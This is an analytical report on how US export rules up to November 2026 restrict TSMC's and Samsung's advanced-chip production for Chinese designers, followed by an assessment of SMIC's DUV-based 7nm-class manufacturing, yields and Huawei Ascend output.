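Bosch reported its own violations and cooperated, which usually reduces a penalty. TSMC also went to the authorities, but BIS normally gives full credit only to a company that comes forward before the government learns of the problem from another source. The timing of TSMC's notice could change its penalty by hundreds of millions of dollars.

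The US government also has reasons not to seek the maximum fine. When the possible fine became public, TSMC had just promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and the American and Taiwanese governments were starting trade talks. A $1 billion fine would be less than three days of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and would hurt the company much less than losing access to American chipmaking equipment.

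## US rules for TSMC's other Chinese customers

Until October 2022 most Chinese chip designers could order advanced chips from TSMC in their own names, without an intermediary like Sophgo. Some of those chips helped Chinese weapons research. Phytium, a company in Tianjin with state-owned shareholders, designs general-purpose processors for servers and supercomputers. In April 2021 Ellen Nakashima and Gerry Shih reported in the Washington Post that a supercomputer with Phytium processors was simulating heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The machine belonged to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a military institute that the United States had put on the Entity List in 1999. Phytium had used American software to design the processors, and TSMC had made them in Taiwan.

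TSMC probably broke no rule. Phytium was not on the Entity List, and the foreign direct product rule for Huawei did not apply to it. TSMC also had little chance of knowing where the chips would go. A processor that calculates the airflow around an airliner can do the same for a missile. At least some of Phytium's orders came through Alchip, a Taiwanese company that prepares other firms' designs for production. Alchip earned 39% of its 2020 revenue from Phytium and said Phytium had assured it that the products were for civilian use. The security case against open access is that a foundry that sells capable chips to a Chinese company cannot control what the Chinese military does with them.

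It is harder to say how much TSMC's chips helped the weapons research. Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2016 to 2018, ran on processors designed in China and reportedly made there on an older process, so the institute could have had a powerful computer without TSMC. Newer chips let researchers run more simulations for the same money and electricity. Cutting off Phytium could slow the work and raise its cost, but was unlikely to stop it.

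BIS added Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List the same week, and the South China Morning Post reported that TSMC had suspended new orders from Phytium. The listing mainly covered goods of American origin. BIS did not extend the foreign direct product rule to Phytium until October 2022, so TSMC seems to have dropped Phytium well before American law clearly required it.

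### Performance limits and Biren's chip

In October 2022 BIS set limits on the chips themselves, because a list of restricted companies works only if officials know which companies to put on it. Anyone sending a chip to China needed a licence if the chip both scored 4,800 or more on a measure of computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The transfer rate mattered because companies train large AI models on many linked processors, which constantly pass results to each other. The limits applied to chips from TSMC through a new version of the foreign direct product rule.

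Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that TSMC had suspended production for Biren, a Shanghai start-up that had presented its BR100 AI processor two months earlier. The BR100 had 77 billion transistors and used TSMC's 7nm process. According to the Financial Times, Biren's website listed the chip's transfer rate as 640 gigabytes per second before the rule and 576 afterwards. The lower rate could bring the chip under one of the rule's two limits, which was enough to avoid the licence requirement.

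BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the transfer rate and relying on computing power, which it now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × R × b

R is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and the factor of 2 counts these as two separate operations. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Nvidia's H100 can carry out about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives the TPP of 15,832 in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Biren advertised 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately, so the BR100 had a TPP of 16,384. TPP measures only peak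 arithmetic, not whether software can reach that peak, so the two figures don't mean that Biren had matched Nvidia.

The 2023 revision also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the dies made on an advanced process. A data-centre chip fell under the strictest control if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Without the density limit, a designer could have split a large processor into several smaller ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and linked them in a server. Some less dense chips fell into a second category with lighter conditions, and chips with a TPP below 1,600 fell into neither. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 was also exempt if it was not designed or marketed for data centres, which exempted most phone and car chips.

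BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says the rules were revised because some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. In the same month as the revision, BIS added 13 Chinese entities to the Entity List, including the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries. Biren then needed a licence for any chips from TSMC, regardless of their performance.

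### From declared performance to a presumption

TSMC could easily apply these limits to a chip only if the customer told the truth about it. Peak performance is hard to work out from a design file, and BIS notes that a customer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the file. The foundry may also ship bare dies to an outside packaging company, which can combine them into a more powerful product.

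The 2023 revision gave foundries one rough check. If a product had more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, the foundry had to treat this as a warning sign and investigate before shipping. A designer could avoid the warning by using slightly fewer transistors. The wording also left unclear whether the check covered a large bare die, since HBM is added only during packaging. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limits.

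After TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's processor, the Commerce Department used a letter, which is faster than a new rule. Such a letter tells a company that it needs a licence for certain goods, and it binds that company without a published regulation. Reuters reported that the November 2024 order to TSMC was such a letter and covered AI accelerators and graphics processors at 7nm or below. The order did not cover phone chips. It also applied only to TSMC, so a Chinese designer could in principle have taken the same chip to Samsung.

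BIS's January 2025 rule applied to packaging companies and to every foundry that uses American technology. BIS now presumes that any logic chip (one that processes data rather than storing it) made at 16nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip, and the foundry needs a licence unless a trusted party vouches for the chip.

BIS accepted three kinds of evidence. A designer that BIS had approved, or that met its criteria for an "authorised" designer, could submit a datasheet or similar statement that the chip's TPP and performance density were below the limits. A foundry that packaged the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, could attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes both options. An approved packaging company could also attest to the transistor count.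 For products without HBM, the transistor limit was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The transistor count is easy to check because the company estimates it from die area. It multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the dies in the package. TSMC's original 7nm process fits roughly 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 30 billion transistors correspond to about 330 mm². By the same estimate, Huawei's Ascend 910B die has about 61 billion. Had this test been in force, TSMC could not have cleared Sophgo's order by counting transistors, even if it had believed Sophgo's account of the chip's purpose.

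The first lists named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, and 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC and ASE, the Taiwanese market leader. Companies headquartered in China can't join either list, because BIS fears they would come under pressure to give foundries false information. Authorised designers must be headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls, and must have no Chinese parent company.

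A Chinese designer therefore couldn't vouch for its own chip, but it could still use TSMC if the chip was small enough and an approved company packaged it. Chinese packaging companies lost this work. Under the 2025 rule, a designer of phone chips had to change packagers and do more paperwork, but it could keep using TSMC.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS released its next rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Most of the rule concerns data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but a shorter part on foundries ended the 2025 arrangement. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS no longer accepts a transistor count from the foundry or the packager if the designer is in China or has an ultimate parent company headquartered there.

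| Who vouches for a chip at 16nm or below | What they attest | Chinese designers, January 2025 | Chinese designers, since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | TPP and performance density are below the limits | Not available | Not available |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside China | Fewer than 30 billion transistors | Available | Not available |
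| An approved packaging company | Fewer than 30 billion transistors | Available | Not available |

A Chinese designer's only remaining option is to apply for a licence. BIS considers the designer's location and its parent separately, so a Shanghai company can't regain access by ordering through a subsidiary in Munich. Nor can it avoid the requirement by shipping the finished chips to another country, because a new provision requires a licence for any destination if the chip falls under the strictest control and its designer is neither approved nor authorised.

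The change also affects designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and in several groups of countries that already needed licences for advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the change as giving the government "critical oversight" of companies from these countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the evasion the rule is meant to prevent. Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia that divides an AI processor into chips that are each below the transistor limit. A Korean or Taiwanese foundry then makes them without a licence.

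### One chip under three sets of rules

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a driver-assistance chip and TSMC makes it at 7nm. The chip has 25 billion transistors and no HBM, and an approved company packages it in Taiwan. It can carry out 64 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 64 × 8 = 1,024.

| Rules in force | What decides the case | Result |
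|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | TPP is 1,024, below the lowest limit of 1,600 | No licence |
| February 2025 | BIS presumes that the chip is restricted, but the packager attests to fewer than 30 billion transistors | No licence |
| December 2026 | BIS presumes that the chip is restricted, and the packager's count no longer helps a Chinese designer | Licence needed |

In late 2023 TSMC would have relied on the designer's own figures. The chip had no HBM and was too small for the warning about 50 billion transistors, so its size would not have prompted an investigation. By February 2025 the packager's statement, rather than the designer's figures, determined whether TSMC needed a licence. The November 2024 letter to TSMC probably did not prevent it from making the chip, because the letter concerned AI accelerators and graphics processors. In December 2026 TSMC needs a licence for the same chip.

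TSMC could still make an identical chip for MediaTek without a licence, because MediaTek is an approved designer and could supply a datasheet showing the chip's TPP of 1,024. The current rule therefore treats identical chips differently depending on who designed them.

### What TSMC and Samsung stopped

TSMC reacted within days. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that TSMC had ordered a halt to affected work at 16nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence (The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026). Affected Chinese designers can generally still use 28nm and 40nm processes if their chips have no HBM and need no advanced packaging. Publicly, TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules as applicable.

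The conditions on 28nm orders appear stricter than the presumption, which starts at 16nm. They make sense as a precaution because advanced packaging could combine several older dies into one powerful processor. Without such packaging, 28nm is of little use for large AI chips. TSMC's 28nm process fits roughly 15 million transistors into a square millimetre, about a sixth as many as its 7nm process. The 25 billion transistors in the example above would need about 1,700 mm², twice the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once.

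Another source in the same report said that some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7nm process before 19 November, although Reuters could not verify how. This is hard to reconcile with the November 2024 letter. The chips may have fallen outside the letter's description of AI processors, or BIS may have let the January 2025 rule replace the letter. If the source is right, China depended directly on TSMC for AI chips for two years longer than the letter suggested.

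TSMC also told staff to look more closely at customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders from overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan.

Samsung also suspended some deliveries. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, relaying the Financial Times, names two of Samsung's Chinese customers: Kunlun, the chip unit of the internet company Baidu, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Both had been looking for alternatives to scarce Nvidia processors. The Financial Times did not establish that Samsung had stopped deliveries to either, and 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, notes that the scale of Samsung's halt is unconfirmed.

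TSMC can absorb the loss because Chinese customers account for only a small share of its revenue and can still order mature chips. Samsung's foundry business is much smaller and has more trouble filling its production lines, so each Chinese customer probably matters more to it.

### Phones and cars

Asianet Newsable also reports that TSMC and Samsung had notified consumer electronics companies of suspensions, and lists Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo as Chinese companies for which TSMC makes phone processors. Rumours then spread on social media that TSMC had cut off all three. Kiến Thức's *TSMC siết đơn chip Trung Quốc, Xiaomi và OPPO bị ảnh hưởng?* found no confirmation and notes that the chip's designer matters more than the phone's brand. Many of the three companies' phones use processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek. Both are approved designers, so a Xiaomi phone with a Qualcomm processor should be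 unaffected.

Xiaomi's own XRING processor is at much greater risk. Xiaomi says the first version, the XRING O1 of 2025, is a 3nm chip with 19 billion transistors. Kiến Thức notes that neither Xiaomi nor TSMC has confirmed that TSMC makes the XRING, although few other companies could make it. Under the 2025 rule, a packager could have cleared a chip of that size, but such a chip now needs a licence. Oppo closed its chip-design subsidiary in 2023, so it probably has little left to lose directly.

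An industry insider told the Financial Times that Washington would probably approve licences for phone chips but that the process could delay production significantly. Phone makers design each new model's circuit board and software around one processor, so Xiaomi could replace the XRING with a Qualcomm chip in a later model, but not in one that is about to go on sale. Repeated delays could therefore push Chinese phone makers back to American and Taiwanese designs, even if BIS eventually approves every application. More of China's dependence on TSMC would then be indirect, through the chips TSMC makes for American and Taiwanese designers.

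Cars are more exposed in one respect, because Chinese companies design many of the driver-assistance processors that Chinese carmakers use. These processors are also closer to the performance limits. One that performs 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a plausible figure for a car with advanced self-driving functions, has a TPP of 4,000. The Chinese carmaker Nio says its own 5nm driving chip has more than 50 billion transistors. Even in 2025, a packager could not have cleared that chip on its transistor count.

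### The objection that the rule covers ordinary chips

Companies object that the rule restricts many products that have nothing to do with AI data centres. Manufacturers use the 16nm and 14nm processes, which are about ten years old, for televisions, phones and cars. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC paused shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied. An industry source told Nikkei that the scope was "far beyond only chips for data centers" and that start-ups in many Asian countries would suffer.

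The presumption at 16nm and 14nm dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new. Only the ways some designers can rebut it have changed. This distinction makes little difference to a Chinese company that makes television chips. Concern has also been reported about the effect on Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies. Six Korean companies are on the list of approved packagers, and their attestations have lost much of their value.

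BIS justified such a broad rule in 2025 by arguing that foundries can reliably verify little about a chip except its process and transistor count. It also noted that companies had asked for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the limits.

A comparison with Nvidia's A100, a 7nm AI processor from 2020, supports the decision to stop accepting a count below 30 billion transistors, which was enough to overcome the presumption in 2025. The A100 has 54 billion transistors on a die of 826 mm² and a TPP of 4,992. Scaled down evenly to 25 billion transistors, it would have a TPP of about 2,300 and a density of about 6.0, both above the 2023 limits for a small data-centre chip. A packager could truthfully have attested to 25 billion transistors, removing the presumption for a chip that was in fact restricted, and the designer would only have had to lie about its performance.

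Nevertheless, BIS could have made the rule narrower. It could have kept the packager's count for much smaller chips, say those below 10 billion transistors, or exempted phone processors after testing samples. A lower limit would have spared many television chips but would not have helped Xiaomi, and a designer could still have linked many small AI chips, though they would have run slower and used more electricity. Whether the broad rule is justified depends mainly on how quickly BIS handles applications for harmless chips. A wait of a few weeks mostly adds paperwork, but a Chinese designer of phone chips can't plan a product around TSMC if a licence takes six months.

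### TSMC's plant in Nanjing

TSMC also needs American permission to run its plant in Nanjing, which makes chips at 16nm and 28nm. The October 2022 rule restricted the supply of American equipment to plants in China that make logic chips at 16nm, 14nm or below. TSMC received a one-year exemption and later an open-ended one. In September 2025 the United States announced that it would withdraw this exemption at the end of the year, after which suppliers would have needed a separate licence for each delivery. TSMC said on 1 January 2026 that it had obtained an annual licence covering the whole plant. It will need another to keep this arrangement in 2027.

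Taiwan's economics ministry put the plant at about 3% of TSMC's capacity in 2025. If the licence lapsed, TSMC could keep running its installed machines for a while but would gradually run short of spare parts and service.

Chinese designers can't avoid the November 2026 rule by ordering from a plant in China. BIS regulates transfers within a country as well as exports, so a Chinese company that orders 16nm chips from Nanjing for delivery in Shanghai probably needs the same licence as one that orders from Taiwan. Nanjing's 28nm lines are less affected, because TSMC's new guidance generally allows 28nm orders. Chinese manufacturers can also make 28nm chips, so TSMC will have to compete for that business on price.

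### Licences and retaliation by early December

Accounts published up to the start of December describe paused deliveries and planned licence applications, but no decisions on those applications. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions a conditional 30-day exemption for shipments already on their way, which gave some customers until about 19 December. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule, but the restrictions apply in the meantime.

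China warned the United States of retaliation, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Beijing has little reason to punish TSMC, since Chinese companies still buy its mature chips and need its cooperation with their licence applications. Retaliating against American companies, or restricting the materials they import from China, would avoid harming these customers but would not oblige TSMC to resume any orders.

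A Chinese designer that needs an advanced chip and can't get a licence now has to turn to SMIC. Asianet Newsable notes that SMIC was short of capacity before these orders stopped, and these designers will have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's most advanced lines.

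## What SMIC can make without EUV machines

*SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as China's only producer of 7nm-class chips and reports that its lines ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints these chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. DUV can still produce very fine patterns, but each wafer takes more work and probably yields fewer good dies than one from TSMC.

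### Why fine patterns are hard to print with DUV light

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a chip layer through its optics onto the wafer. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The best DUV machines raise it by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the mask, the direction of the light and the light-sensitive coating. Engineers have lowered k₁, but for evenly spaced lines it cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and factories cannot comfortably go below about 0.28.

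| | DUV with water | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193nm | 13.5nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| Narrowest line at k₁ = 0.28 | 40nm | 11.5nm |
| Pitch at k₁ = 0.28 | 80nm | 23nm |
| Pitch at the physical limit, k₁ = 0.25 | 71nm | 20nm |

Pitch is the width of one line plus the gap beside it. Factories usually use EUV at somewhat wider pitches than these, because random variation in the light causes defects at such small sizes.

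In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through a Huawei phone processor and measured the wiring in each layer. The lowest layer had a pitch of 32.5nm. Printing that in one DUV exposure would require a k₁ of 0.11, less than half the physical minimum. Some of the middle layers had a pitch of 80 to 82nm, almost exactly the practical limit given by the formula.

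### Double and quadruple patterning

Factories get below the limit by building a fine pattern from a coarser one. In self-aligned double patterning, wires at a pitch of 40nm take five steps:

1. A DUV machine prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80nm, and an etching machine trims them to about 20nm wide.
2. Another machine coats the wafer with a thin film, which covers the tops and sides of the lines.
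3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. A further etch removes the temporary lines and leaves the walls. There are now two walls for every printed line, so the pitch is 40nm.
5. The factory etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4 with the walls as the new temporary lines, which halves the pitch again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC forms the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor, by going from a 128nm pattern to 32nm this way. The 32.5nm wires are also consistent with quadruple patterning, and the next two layers, at 38 and 40nm, are consistent with double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner found no wiring on N6, a TSMC process of similar density, that needed more than double patterning.

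This method produces unbroken parallel lines, but a circuit needs wires that start and stop. The factory has to cut the lines with another exposure, or with several if the cuts are too close together for one. Each exposure needs its own mask.

A DUV machine that exposes 280 wafers an hour can finish only 70 an hour if a layer needs four exposures. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* supposes that SMIC exposes its finest layers at least four times. But if Ahmad and Wagner are right about the method, one exposure makes the whole grid, and more of the extra time goes into coating, etching and cutting. In both cases, SMIC needs more equipment per wafer.

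The second problem is alignment. Suppose the machine places each exposure with a typical error of 2nm. Two exposures will then be misaligned by about √(2² + 2²) = 2.8nm. The finest wires in Huawei's processor are 21.5 to 24nm wide, with gaps of roughly 10nm between them, so a 2.8nm error takes up more than a quarter of the gap. A misplaced cut can damage the neighbouring wire. The walls in self-aligned patterning avoid this error because they position themselves, but an uneven film or a badly trimmed line makes their spacing irregular.

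Extra steps also lower the yield, because each one can leave a particle, a broken line or a short circuit. If each extra step ruins 0.2% of the dies, 60 extra steps ruin about 11%.

### What teardowns found in Huawei's phones

SMIC calls its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3 instead of labelling them in nanometres, perhaps to avoid provoking more sanctions, as Cnews.cz suggests. Outsiders have learned most of what they know about these processes by taking Huawei's phones apart.

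SMIC made Huawei's 2023 comeback phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, on its N+2 process. Based on that chip, MERICS puts SMIC about five years behind TSMC. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements support this. The basic circuit cell takes up about 22% more area on N+2 than on N+3. If density is inversely proportional to cell area, N+2 fits about 93 million transistors into a square millimetre, close to the 91 million of TSMC's original 7nm process.

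Huawei introduced the Kirin 9030 chip in its Mate 80 phones in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the chip's manufacturing process as N+3, an improved 7nm-class process, and called it "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) said N+3's performance was approaching 5nm class. The density figures fit the earlier, more cautious description better.

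| Process | In phones from | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC 7nm | 2018 | 91 |
| TSMC 5nm | 2020 | about 138 |
| TSMC N6 | 2021 | 108 |
| SMIC N+2 | 2023 | about 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | 2025 | 113 |
| TSMC N3P | 2025 | about 224 |

N+3 falls between TSMC's processes of 2018 and 2020, so SMIC was five to seven years behind in 2025 and had not narrowed the gap since 2023. N+3 was about half as dense as the process TSMC was using for phone chips that year. It is still impressive that N+3 beats N6, because TSMC prints several N6 layers with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026).

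SMIC increased transistor density partly by making the layout more compact. It uses only two fins per transistor, which saves space but reduces the current each transistor can carry, and it places electrical contacts directly above the transistor's active area. Ahmad and Wagner found a single set of standard cells in the Kirin 9030, while TSMC offers N6 customers both a compact set and a faster one, so designers can use extra area where speed matters.

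The phone processor lags further in speed and power consumption than in density. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Even Apple's M1, a 5nm chip from 2020, is 57% faster at about the same power. Huawei's core designs account for some of this gap, so the comparison overstates how far behind SMIC's manufacturing is.

### What could follow N+3

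Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible N+4 process with a density of about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, equal to TSMC's 5nm. SMIC would have to cut cell height by another 13%, place the transistor gates closer together and probably use quadruple patterning on more layers. Each change is plausible alone, but together they leave little room for error. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will probably use N+4. If that is the first product made on the process, SMIC will have reached this density eight years after TSMC did in 2020.

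Huawei also plans to stack circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It splits one block of logic between two dies and bonds them face to face with very dense connections, which shortens some of the wires. For a folded Kirin chip planned for 2026, Huawei reports 54% higher density, 41% lower power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. The density figure includes the circuits on both layers but the area of only one, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table. Ahmad and Wagner use the same method to calculate a density of 460 million for AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI processor, and 295 million for the chip on Huawei's roadmap for 2031.

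Stacking also lowers yield because both dies have to work. If 70% of phone dies are good, as Epoch AI assumes, about half of randomly paired stacks would work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would be good, and little more than 1% of pairs would work. Testing dies before bonding helps, but the factory still loses the bad ones. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030.

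### SMIC's Ascend dies

Teardowns have revealed less about SMIC's AI chips because many of the Ascend processors that outsiders opened contained TSMC dies. The Ascend 910B die measures about 666 mm², while TechInsights gives 456 mm² for the main die of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made. Much of the difference must come from Huawei's design, because TSMC later turned out to have made 910B dies of that size too. An early analysis covered by Tom's Hardware had attributed the 910B to SMIC's N+1 process and taken the large die as a possible sign of low transistor density.

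The newest model, the Ascend 950, is a better test of what SMIC can do. Epoch AI says its two main dies are made on N+3. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because the process was new and the dies would be too large to yield well. The 950's dies are smaller, at about 400 mm² each, which seems to resolve that objection. By May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) described smaller dies and advanced packaging as a way to get reasonable yields.

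Epoch AI's physical evidence for the layout is a purported photograph, which cannot show what process is used to make the chip. N+3 is still a reasonable inference, because SMIC already makes phone chips on it and Huawei has little reason to design a new flagship chip for an older process.

On 8-bit calculations, the Ascend 950 has about half the peak performance of Nvidia's 2022 H100. On 4-bit calculations, Nvidia's B300, an improved Blackwell, is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950. The B300 has about twice the die area and, on TSMC's 5nm generation, roughly 1.2 times the density, which together account for a factor of about 2.4. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from power, clock speed and the design of the arithmetic units. The density of SMIC's process therefore directly explains only a small part of the gap.

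### From defects to annual output

A wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm², and the yield formula given earlier shows how much output depends on process quality. The table is based on 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, all used for these dies. The last column gives the number of finished chips, each made from two good dies, if 75% of the pairs survive packaging, the rate reported for the Ascend 910C.

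| Defects per cm² | Share of good dies | Good dies per wafer | Good dies per year | Finished processors per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 41 | 9.9 million | 3.7 million |
| 0.2 | 26% | 21 | 5.1 million | 1.9 million |
| 0.26 | 18% | 14 | 3.4 million | 1.3 million |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3 | 0.7 million | 0.26 million |

TSMC's 7nm process had reached roughly 0.1 defects per square centimetre by 2020. SMIC does not publish its figure. The third row matches Epoch AI's example, which assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone die. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) repeats a rumour that SMIC's 7nm yield is only 30%, which is hard to interpret without the die size. For a 665 mm² die, that yield would mean a respectable 0.18 defects per square centimetre. For a phone die, it would mean almost 0.9, and SMIC could then make hardly any large AI dies.

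At 0.26 defects per cm², 35% of Huawei's smaller, 400 mm² dies work. A wafer holds about 143 of them, so it yields 50 good dies, compared with 14 of the larger die. Each smaller die has less computing power, but the total area of working silicon more than doubles.

Low yield hurts Huawei more by reducing the number of processors it gets from each wafer than by raising the cost of each one. If SMIC charges $20,000 for an N+3 wafer, probably well above what TSMC charged for 7nm, the main dies in one Ascend 950 cost about $1,070 at 50 good dies per wafer and 75% packaging survival. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the version with the faster memory, so Huawei could still make money at much worse yields.

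### How many advanced wafers SMIC makes

Published estimates of China's advanced capacity differ widely, partly because they count different things. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) relays the lowest estimate, and Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* compares it with two others.

| Estimate | What it covers | Wafers per month | Method |
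|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, February 2026 | 7nm and 5nm class, China | Under 20,000 | Unnamed sources |
| SemiAnalysis, for 2025 | Advanced nodes, SMIC | About 50,000 | Model of SMIC's expansion |
| UBS | 28nm, 22nm and below, China | 30,000–50,000 | Bank's estimate |

UBS's total includes much older processes, so the 7nm portion must be considerably smaller. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 advanced wafers at SMIC alone, unless that figure also includes processes well above 7nm. The Nikkei figure is more consistent with UBS's and is safer to use.

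A wafer holds about 450 Kirin 9030 dies, of which about 310 work at 0.26 defects per square centimeter. If Huawei needs 30 million of them a year, they take about 8,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.07 million Ascend 950s for 2026 adds roughly 4,700 wafers a month, including packaging losses. That leaves at most about 7,000 wafers a month of SMIC's capacity for Huawei's server and network chips and for all other customers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this shortage as a more immediate problem for China's AI chip companies than their design skills. It was written in July, before the November rule sent more designers to SMIC.

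China's chipmakers aim to reach 100,000 wafers a month by early 2027 or early 2028, and to add another 500,000 by 2030, according to Nikkei. The first target looks doubtful. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key machines early but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so the machines might not be part of working production lines in 2026. He expected SMIC's total capacity to rise by about 40,000 wafers a month that year, and much of that is likely to be for mature chips.

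SMIC's strong sales don't show what it can make without EUV machines either. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8% from China. Zhao attributed the unexpected growth to AI-related demand, but the examples he gave were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. These chips support AI servers but aren't AI processors, and foundries generally make them on mature processes.

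### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Ascend processors for 2025 nearly matches the SemiAnalysis forecast given earlier. For 2026 the main figures are further apart.

| Source | Figure for 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million processors | Model of memory supply for each version |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | 1.5 million processors | Huawei's reported expectation |
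| Bloomberg, relayed by Particle News | 600,000 Ascend 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies of all types | Reported company plan |

The 1.6 million dies in the last row would make about 800,000 processors before packaging losses, because each current flagship has two main dies. That is roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate. Bloomberg reported the plan in 2025, when the 950 was not yet in mass production, and Huawei may have raised its targets since. Epoch AI counts 750,000 units of the 950PR (which has slower but more plentiful memory), 320,000 of the faster 950DT and 430,000 older 910Cs. The 910Cs rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. But its total matches the Wall Street Journal's, which used a different method, so more than a million processors seems more likely than 800,000.

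The total computing power of the AI processors Huawei makes each year could fall in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that its 2026 processors equal 880,000 H100s. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would not reach the equivalent of about 1 million H100s until 2028. It can avoid a drop in 2027 if it finds more foreign memory or keeps making large numbers of its 950PR processor, but extra wafers from SMIC would not be enough.

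### Huawei-linked factories and Hua Hong

Beijing is trying to spread advanced production beyond SMIC. Tom's Hardware reports that two companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines and development capacity, including for processes more advanced than 10nm. A pilot line proves that a process can work but does not supply many customers, and neither company has shown volume production at 7nm.

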